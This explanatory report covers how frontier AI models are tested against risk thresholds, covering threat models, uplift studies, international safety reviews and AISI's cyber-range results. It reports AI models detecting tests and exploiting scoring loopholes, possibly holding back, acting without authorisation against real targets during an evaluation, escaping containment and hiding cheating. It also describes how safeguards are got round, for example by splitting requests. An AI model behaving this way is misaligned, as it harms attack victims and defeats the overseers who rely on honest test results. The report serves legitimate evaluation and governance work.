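# Capability evaluations and risk thresholds in frontier AI safety assessments

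## From a dangerous ability to a decision: the basic ideas

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform a task relevant to a particular harm, such as finding a security hole in a company's software or guiding an untrained person through laboratory work with a pathogen. A threshold is a limit, set beforehand, at which the result becomes a reason to add protections, restrict access or withhold the model. Since 2023, several developers of advanced AI have published plans that link evaluations to thresholds, and governments have set up institutes that run their own tests.

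Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise research and answer medical questions, whereas a chess program only plays chess. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices published days before the first international AI Safety Summit, defined the term by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The models it covers therefore change over time, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it. Testing is necessary because these models are general. A developer who trains a model to write good code also unintentionally trains it to write parts of a cyberattack, and has to find out how many.

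The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a criminal's use of a model to plan a break-in is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how often criminals try this, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

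They also separate capabilities from propensities. A capability is what a model can do, and how well, under given conditions, while a propensity is what it tends to do. A model may be able to break into a network but never do so unless a user asks. In deliberate misuse, the user supplies the intent, so capability gets most of the attention and propensity matters mainly as the model's readiness to refuse. Both matter when the concern is that a model will do harm unprompted.

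### A novice and a company network

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a new model that might help someone with no training in computer security break into a company's network, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

The work starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could cause the harm, how, and where the AI would help. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds each threat model from an attacker, a method and a target. (The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.) In the paper's worked example, which is close to this one, a "technical non-expert" uses AI to find and exploit software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

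The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises laying out the attack as a kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and looking for the bottlenecks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The novice has to learn what software the company runs, find a flaw in it, write or adapt code that exploits the flaw, move from the first machine to others and encrypt the files. Some of these steps take only a search engine and patience. The developer wants to know which steps stop novices today, and whether the model would get them past those steps.

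Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turn such an account into an amount of money. With single figures in place of their ranges of estimates, the calculation is a multiplication:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of passing each step, because in their simplified model the attacker must get through every step. As an invented example, suppose the attack has five steps, and a novice who reaches a step has an 80% chance of passing it, except at the step of exploiting the flaw, where the chance is 5%. The whole attack then succeeds about 2% of the time. An AI model that raises the chance at the hard step to 50% raises the total to about 20%, while one that makes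 an easy step certain raises it only to 2.6%. With 1,000 such attackers, two attempts each per year and damage of 100,000 dollars per success, help at the hard step raises the expected damage from about 4 million dollars a year to about 41 million. The difference is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the AI model adds to a stated baseline. The baseline here is a world where novices have no AI help.

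If another 1,000 people try because of the model's reputation, the damage doubles again, but no test of the model would detect the change. This is why Murray and colleagues call a measured capability an imperfect proxy for risk. A test mostly helps estimate the chance of success. The number of attackers and the size of the damage depend on people, victims and defences.

Choosing which attacks to model takes judgement. Goemans and colleagues begin with the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged", meaning that systems do well on some hard tasks and fail at easier ones, which weakens this reasoning. Murray and colleagues drop combinations they consider unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This makes sense for a world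 without AI, but it could exclude the very attacks that AI might make realistic. They partly compensate by pairing some scenarios, with a small victim in one and a large victim in the other, to see whether AI lets the same attackers go after larger victims.

### From the test to the release

Evaluators cannot test the model on a real company, so they choose proxy tasks that are safe to run and where success tends to go with success at the real task. Goemans and colleagues propose capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark each attempt by checking whether the solver produced the string. One set of challenges would test whether the model can find flaws, and another whether it can exploit them.

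The evaluators then have to decide whether to test people using the model or the model alone. In an uplift experiment, some people attempt the tasks with the model's help and others without it, and the uplift is how much better the first group does. In an automated test, the model works alone, with software that lets it run commands and hacking tools. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests even for threats that involve human attackers, because a criminal with some technical skill could build the model into an agent that achieves more than the criminal would by chatting with it. In both designs, the result depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting the model's best performance.

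Many tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring, so their results can be compared across models and over time. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries, looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model and changing their approach as they learn. A red team can find problems that benchmark designers did not anticipate, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low.

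Developers rarely run every test on every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a rough order, from the least resource-intensive tests to the most. If the new model scores below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, the assessment can often stop. Otherwise, evaluators test the particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, in this case perhaps exploiting a flaw without a ready-made tool. If the model seems able to get past every bottleneck, they simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish. In practice the steps overlap. The Forum distinguishes an "evaluation", which is a single structured test, from an "assessment", which adds expert analysis of what the results mean for the risk.

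A score can guide the decision only after someone has set a limit. Developers can define that limit by the computing power used in training, the model's abilities, or the probability and severity of harm. For cyber risks, they mostly use abilities. Microsoft's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum listed it in January 2026, rates a model "high" if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a low-to-medium skilled person in carrying out highly disruptive attacks. The novice's break-in might well meet that threshold, depending on what "meaningful" and "highly disruptive" cover.

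Goemans and colleagues try to define such words precisely. In their template, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. To set a pass mark for this, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score on the same challenges using only internet search. They can ask experts to estimate these scores or measure them by experiment, though a paid volunteer may not persist as a criminal would.

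The UK government suggested in 2023 that thresholds should be based on observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met a threshold. It doubted that tests alone could achieve this. More than two years later, the Frontier Model Forum reported that "significant" uplift still had no agreed definition, and that nobody knew which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. Developers therefore consider several tests together and use their judgement. One remedy the government listed is a buffer, a lower threshold that triggers action before the model reaches the level of real concern.

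If the model crosses the line, the developer can add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. To stop the novice, the developer might train the model to refuse requests for attack code, run filters that detect such requests, check who the users are and close the accounts of known criminals. Developers layer several safeguards because each one can fail. For example, a user may get past a refusal by splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces. Safeguards may also block a company's own security staff, who need to find the same flaws as an attacker in order to fix them.

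The developer then tests again with the safeguards on to judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains. These tests show what an ordinary user could do, whereas the tests without safeguards show what someone could do after stealing the model or stripping its protections.

In the end, the developer decides whether to release the model to everyone, offer it to a few vetted customers, keep it for internal use, or stop training. The government's catalogue recommends small or reversible steps before large or irreversible ones. Publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is the clearest irreversible step, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Many developers make if-then commitments, promising to take a specific measure if a model reaches a specific threshold. In the novice's case, a developer might promise that if the model can guide untrained people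 through a break-in they could not otherwise manage, the developer will not release it publicly until the filters have withstood an outside red team.

Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer write out the whole chain as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Critics can then see which link they doubt. The paper itself gives several reasons for doubt, including that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a model once it is on sale. Goemans and colleagues deliberately take the acceptable level of risk as given from outside the argument, since it depends on the model's benefits and on people's values.

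Murray and colleagues disagree with Goemans and colleagues about whether the chain should be expressed in words or numbers. Murray and colleagues argue that a developer who doesn't measure risk cannot know how far the safeguards have reduced it, or whether they are enough. Goemans and colleagues argue, in effect, that a numerical limit would suggest a precision that nobody can yet deliver. The second view looks stronger for decisions today, and Murray and colleagues partly concede this, since they advise against basing decisions on their own exact figures for now. Their better argument is that experts can use numbers to find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with the word "meaningful".

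### The four parts of risk management

Bengio and colleagues sort the practices of AI risk management into four parts that form a repeating cycle. Identification means finding and describing risks, and includes threat modelling. Analysis and evaluation means working out how large a risk is and comparing it with a criterion. Mitigation means choosing and applying measures to reduce the risk. Governance, which they draw at the centre of the cycle, connects the other three parts to an organisation's decisions. It covers who is responsible, what the organisation must document and report, and how employees can raise an alarm.

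Capability evaluations, along with benchmarks, red-teaming and audits, are mainly part of risk analysis and evaluation. They also help with risk identification, because a test sometimes reveals an ability that nobody had thought to worry about. In analysis, evaluators compare test results against thresholds. In mitigation, a threshold is the "if" in an if-then commitment, and reaching it triggers the response. A developer can define a threshold precisely but make only a vague promise about how it will respond.

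Mitigation raises the question of how much risk to accept, and the answer depends heavily on governance. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that there was no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

### Who does what

Developers write the threat models, run the largest share of the tests, set their own thresholds, build the safeguards and usually decide on release. They know their models best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models at OpenAI, and recommends that outside parties validate them as well.

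Government institutes provide a second check. UK AISI tests leading systems before and after launch, but it is not a regulator, and techUK (2024), a British trade body, described its tests as early warnings, not as a way to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". The institute's stated reason was that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, UK AISI wrote that the results can give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".

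Independent evaluators outside government check developers' claims and bring expertise that a company may lack. The value of their findings depends on how much access the developer gives them. The UK government listed enough time, versions of the model without safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) among the things evaluators need. An evaluator who sees only the finished product can determine whether the novice gets past the filters, but not what would happen if someone stole the model and removed the filters.

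Scientific panels, such as the one behind the *International AI Safety Report*, assess the published evidence for governments but do not run these tests. That report makes no policy recommendations. Regulators turn parts of the chain into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets safety and transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and a California law, SB 53, sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incident reporting.

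## How the international scientific reviews are made and what they conclude

The best-known scientific review of AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI. DSIT, the UK government's science and technology ministry, published an interim version in 2024. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before a summit in France, and the second came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

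### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. For the 2026 edition, he led a writing team of more than 30 people, with two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

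The nominees give only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues consider every reviewer's comments and adopt them "where appropriate", so neither a government nor a company can veto a sentence. The lack of a veto matters because the report assesses the safety practices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were among the companies that commented. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. Bengio's team avoids that bargaining, but as a result no government has agreed to the findings. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

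The report's independence has some practical limits. UK AISI supplied nine of the fourteen members of its secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. Nothing suggests that the institute steered the text, and the writers state that they had full discretion over it. The connection is still relevant when the report discusses government testing.

Because the report makes no policy recommendations, its chapter on risk management describes what developers and governments do and how well it seems to work, but doesn't say whether a country should pass a law. This probably makes it easier for governments with opposed views on regulation to nominate people to the same panel. For 2026 the team narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

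### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues present the whole exercise as a response to what they call the "evidence dilemma". Taken apart, the argument has five steps:

1. AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.
2. Evidence about the effects of AI comes slowly, because people have to use a system before anyone can study what it does to them, and because developers keep much of what they know private.
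3. Policymakers will therefore face decisions before the evidence is clear.
4. If they act on thin evidence, they may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm.
5. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm in the meantime.

AI companions, chatbots that tens of millions of people use for friendship or romance, are an example of how slowly evidence can accumulate. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, some find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect on social health. A government that wants to protect lonely teenagers has to decide how to do so while the findings conflict.

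This argument can support opposite decisions. An official who wants to regulate can accurately quote the danger of waiting, and one who would rather not can accurately quote the danger of acting too early, because the five steps establish only that each choice has drawbacks. To decide, someone must also judge how large those drawbacks are and whether they can be undone. Some can, as when a legislature repeals a useless reporting rule. A developer cannot take back published weights, so delay does much more harm when the decision concerns the release of dangerous weights than when it concerns a mild and reversible harm.

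The argument also assumes that waiting brings better evidence, which is only partly true of AI, because developers have often replaced a model by the time researchers finish a careful study of it. If time alone does little to settle the question, there is less reason to wait and more reason to adopt measures that produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, including safety evaluations, transparency duties, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

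If-then commitments are another way to deal with the dilemma, because a developer or government decides how to respond before anyone knows who will gain or lose from the response. They only work if someone can choose a sensible trigger and detect when a model has reached it, and the February 2026 edition gives little reason for optimism about either.

### What the February 2026 edition concludes about tests and limits

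Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes that let them score well without doing the intended work. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected until after release. They also report an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict what a model does in real use.

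These problems weaken reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating is capable of it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may have held back, or may have been given the wrong prompts. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards before releasing the models, without requiring proof that the danger was real.

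The writers compared the thresholds in a dozen developers' safety frameworks. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomous behaviour. Their risk levels and responses differ, and the same word can commit two companies to different things. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical", and stops further development at "Critical" until its safeguards meet the matching standard. Meta does not release a model that reaches "High". NVIDIA gives each model a score from 1 to 5, which determines how senior the person or committee approving the assessment must be. Naver, a South Korean company, can respond to an identified risk by opening a system only to authorised users.

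The frameworks rarely state how much risk is too much. Safety rules in aviation and nuclear power set explicit numerical limits on risk, but Bengio and colleagues found that AI developers typically have none. A few frameworks do contain numbers, such as xAI's, which bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, but these scores are only a proxy for risk. Without a stated limit on risk, outsiders have no standard for judging whether a company has accepted too much.

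Outsiders also have no regular opportunity to object when a developer accepts a risk. The writers found no established mechanism for validating that decision before release. Such a mechanism would need someone outside the company who has access to the evidence and a standard to judge it by, and who can do so while the company can still change its decision. Existing outside scrutiny is much weaker. Few outside assessments have examined whether developers follow their own frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and audits are not standardised. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some and neglected others.

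Companies may have confidential arrangements that a literature review could easily miss, but these would hardly count as established mechanisms, so they do little to weaken the finding that none exists. A fairer criticism is that the finding describes 2025, when the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 were so new that the writers thought it too early to judge their effects.

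### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second international review body in 2025. The 40 members of this body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), come from all regions of the world and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

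Like Bengio's other team, the panel relies on published studies and company documents and runs no tests itself. Its mandate is much wider, covering education, farming, jobs, human rights and child safety, though it excludes military uses. Only a small share of its review therefore covers dangerous capabilities.

The panel observes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed "internally defined risk thresholds", but criticises them for defining these limits themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent parties assess. The panel's phrase may seem to contradict the earlier statement that developers rarely use quantitative risk thresholds. However, the documents it cites, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly set limits on what a model can do, which this report calls capability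 thresholds, so the two reviews agree on the facts.

The reviews differ on what evaluators should test. The panel insists that they must test the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. An agent that is harmless in isolation may be dangerous when it has a company's passwords or interacts with a thousand other agents. This is a sound criticism of tests that examine only the model, but testing the whole system before release is even harder, because the developer cannot know every setting in which customers will use the model.

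The panel also describes the evidence dilemma differently. It says that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late. It mentions the opposite danger, that early rules turn out useless or harmful, only by saying that decisions made now have "insufficient scientific grounding". A reader who knows only the UN version would take the dilemma as an argument for acting quickly. Elsewhere the panel calls AI agents "a step change that demands action", which is hard to reconcile with its mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

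### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published its own assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group that included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, Chinese research institutes, and some foreign organisations. Two of the three leaders work in Beijing and one at the University of Cambridge. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the Conference. No summit or assembly of governments commissioned the work. The Conference describes it as a public good for the international community and plans a new edition every year.

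To assess the risks, the group used other people's safety evaluations, records of AI incidents and expert judgement. It also produced its own data by scoring how well 24 countries had prepared to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators in six areas and public information up to 31 August 2026. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical safety and evaluation, compliance checks and accountability. On three indicators, fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements. Two of these indicators were the reporting of incidents and near misses, and the capacity to reduce risks and control deployment.

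These figures are mainly useful for identifying what is missing. Public documents can show that a country has set up an incident reporting system, but not whether it receives any reports. Qiao and colleagues also warn against reading the scores as a ranking or as a judgement on countries outside the sample.

They are more definite about thresholds than either of Bengio's teams. They sort risks by how fast the harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. They want quick containment for frequent harms that spread quickly, and monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up over years, such as those on employment and education. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and keep the means to roll a system back or shut it down. This sorting gives policymakers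 a way to identify which kinds of risk they must act on without waiting for more evidence, which the evidence dilemma lacks. It does not settle how high a threshold should be.

The reviews differ most on catastrophic risk. Qiao and colleagues regard crime and misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, because these already cause harm. They say the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood, and call for forward-looking assessment. The UN panel warns that the gap between growing capabilities and weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". According to Xinhua, Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Both sides acknowledge uncertainty, but they disagree about whether it should raise or lower the priority of a risk.

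Agreement among the reviews is weaker evidence than it seems because they share people and sources and so are not independent, though some overlap is unavoidable in a small field. Bengio leads two of them, and the UN panel cites his earlier report for both the evidence dilemma and the claim that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on that report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the World Internet Conference report, informally reviewed Bengio's earlier report. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, led one of its chapters and also contributed to the Conference's report.

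### AISI's own measurements

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, has no international panel, but it offers a partial check because the institute reports results from its own tests. The report drew on two years of work with more than 30 models. In cybersecurity, the institute found that models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

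AISI measures models against levels of human skill, such as apprentice or expert, and leaves others to decide which level is too dangerous. Its great advantage is that it can give successive models comparable tasks, whereas a literature review has to combine studies that used different methods. But outsiders cannot rerun its private tests, and it depends on developers for much of its access.

The institute's results also complicate one of the UN panel's conclusions. According to the UN's launch page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the report's central warning is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but for some newer models this took hours instead of the minutes it had once taken. Both statements may be true, since safeguards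 can improve a good deal and still fall behind, but the phrase "cannot keep pace" leaves out the improvement.

### How quickly a review goes out of date

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The length therefore at least tripled in a year, which means it doubled every seven and a half months or faster. The UN panel cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the length of certain software tasks doubled every four to seven months.

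With these numbers one can estimate how fast the half-hour figure would age. If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months

task length = 30 minutes × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The evidence in the February edition stops at the beginning of December 2025. If its half-hour figure doubled every seven months, it would reach about an hour and 40 minutes after twelve months, and if it doubled every four months, it would reach four hours. Actual progress seems to have been faster. By December 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, at least sixteen times the February figure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the February figure is for tasks that agents finish reliably rather than often, and the length of task that a model can manage always shrinks as the required success rate rises. Even so, an official who still planned around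 half-hour tasks would badly underestimate what an agent can do unsupervised.

If a figure becomes misleading once it is wrong by a factor of two, then at METR's rates a task-length figure stays usable for four to seven months. In a yearly review, that figure would be misleading for five to eight months of every twelve. About two of the usable months had already passed between the review's evidence cutoff and its publication.

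Statements in words can become outdated just as fast. The February edition judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which it defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch, in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By 23 September 2026, he was describing real cases. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that agents built by leading companies had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He was speaking for himself, so the rule against recommendations did not apply, and he called for immediate action. Someone who had read only the February edition would not have expected these incidents, although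 they do not strictly refute its judgement, since losing control for a time is different from having no way to regain it.

The findings about institutions have stayed accurate for longer. In July, the UN panel still found that developers set their own thresholds without outside verification, and in November Qiao and colleagues still found that verification was a weak point in most of the countries they examined. Such findings hold until a government passes a law or a company signs an agreement, which can make them false in a day.

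Bengio's team has tried to keep up by publishing short Key Updates between editions. In the foreword to the first, from October 2025, he wrote that significant changes can occur within months, "sometimes weeks". That update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological, cyber and oversight risks. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's leaders gave the example of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models were recent when the first edition came out and had since become everyday tools for millions of people. A second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

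An update of this kind can replace an old number or add a warning about a risk that the last edition treated as remote, but it is still slow compared with the pace of the field. The October update came nine months after the first edition. At METR's rates, the length of tasks that agents can complete would have grown by a factor of between two and a half and nearly five in that time. The UN panel has the same problem. It plans thematic briefs on pressing issues, but its next annual report is due only in time for a meeting in May 2027.

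Publishing reviews more often also cannot supply evidence that nobody has released. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. A review based on published work will miss most of what those systems can do unless the developers disclose their results or let outsiders test the systems.

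## Testing what a model can do by itself: cyber attacks and long tasks

Outsiders with access to an unreleased model still have to turn a general worry about it into a task that a computer can run and score. To test whether a model could carry out most of a cyberattack alone, evaluators give it a goal and some tools and see how far it gets without help.

### How evaluators build a test

Evaluators begin with one step of a threat model. In the earlier example of a novice attacking a company, the hard step was exploiting a software flaw, so evaluators would probably test that first. They might build a capture-the-flag challenge around a small server with a similar flaw, and hide the string where only someone who had exploited the flaw could read it. They can then mark thousands of attempts automatically, but the test leaves out parts of an attack that a program cannot check, such as judging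 how much ransom a victim will pay.

Next, evaluators choose the model's tools. Software around the model, called a scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, so the model can see the result of each attempt and try again. Evaluators also have to seal that computer off from the outside world, and they sometimes fail. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations.

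Evaluators then limit how much computing the model can use, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If the model reaches the limit before it finishes, the attempt counts as a failure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that starts with elicitation. Evaluators try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a suitable scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then score the model on a separate, larger set, so that they do not tune the set-up to the tasks that count. METR runs each of these tasks six times, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated, and correct the scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

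Repeating each test matters because models are inconsistent. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, five attempts will all fail about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the evaluators may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task. A criminal who can make 20 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The average success rate therefore understates the danger when an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence. It is a better guide when one failed attempt alerts the victim.

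Evaluators usually switch off the model's safeguards for these tests. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a model that refused a task was able to do it. A developer may also loosen a safeguard, or a user may find a way around it, without any change in the model's ability. Some customers also get fewer restrictions than others. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of its newest model for approved security users. However, results from these tests describe a model that most people cannot use.

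### Questions, challenges and simulated networks

The easiest test to run is a question set. Evaluators prompt the model with hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, which lets them compare many models quickly. The scores are evidence of what a model knows, but a model may explain perfectly how a type of flaw works and still fail to find one in unfamiliar code. A high score is therefore mainly a reason to run harder tests.

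A capture-the-flag hacking challenge requires the model to use its knowledge. AISI has a suite of 96 such challenges at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for experts with ten years or more. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, whereas no model could complete any of them before April 2025. However, the 70 challenges that AISI uses for comparisons with older models include only eight at expert level, so one unusual task can move the expert-level score by up to 12.5 percentage points.

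Each challenge also tests only one skill, while a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. A model that passes each step 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete five steps 59% of the time, but 32 steps only about 3% of the time. Success at separate challenges is therefore weak evidence that a model can complete a whole attack. To test whole attacks, evaluators build cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must plan, keep track of what it has learned and try another approach when something fails. Ranges take much longer to build than challenges, so institutes have only a few, and each represents one kind of network.

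### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

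The early version of Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A few weeks later, in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Because the two versions of Mythos Preview performed differently, a regulator relying on a test of the model would need to know which version the testers used.

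Both networks were easy targets. Their builders had put in a route for the attacker on purpose, nobody was defending them, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI also expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

### Zero Energy

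On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no further guidance. The builders had not deliberately included a way to do this.

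AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than three in ten attempts, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive because, as AISI notes, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

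AISI has not published how long human attackers take on this range. Some news coverage claimed that the model did in five hours what took people five months, but people spent those five months building the network, not breaking into it. AISI also did not test other companies' models on the range, so the results do not show whether OpenAI is ahead.

How the models worked may matter as much as their scores. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on earlier ranges. The experts had tried to leave no route to find in this test, whereas a test with a planted route mainly shows whether a model can find what an expert has hidden.

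The range also revealed a difference between models that had barely shown up in single challenges. In September 2026, the security evaluator Irregular compared two of the same models on such challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in network attack and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. In finding and exploiting flaws, the averages were 100% and 85%. On Zero Energy, one of the two models always succeeded and the other never did, a much larger difference than those scores alone would suggest.

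### What Zero Energy leaves open

The most important caveat is that a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They were meant to begin outside the protected part of the network. Although they had no login credentials, they in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result therefore does not show that they could have broken in from outside. It still has some value, because defenders commonly plan on the assumption that an intruder will eventually get a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

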